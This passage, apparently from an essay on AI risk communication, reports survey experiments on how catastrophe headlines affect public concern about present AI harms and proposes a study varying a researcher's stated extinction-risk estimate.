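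The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. One result favoured the critics, as people in the second experiment who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But that result fell just short of significance once the researchers corrected for testing dozens of hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

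This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. But reading five headlines once is very different from living through a month like September 2026. Critics are also concerned about how legislators spend their time and what newspapers have room to cover, which a survey of individual readers can't measure.

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the p(doom) itself, though it would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign readers to versions of an article about Hubinger that give his estimate as 1, 10 or 50 percent, or that say only that he calls the risk serious. They could then ask readers what Hubinger thinks might happen and by when, how likely they themselves think it is, and whether they would support a pause.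 If the answers were the same at 10 percent as at 50, the figure would add little to the news that someone in Hubinger's job is afraid.
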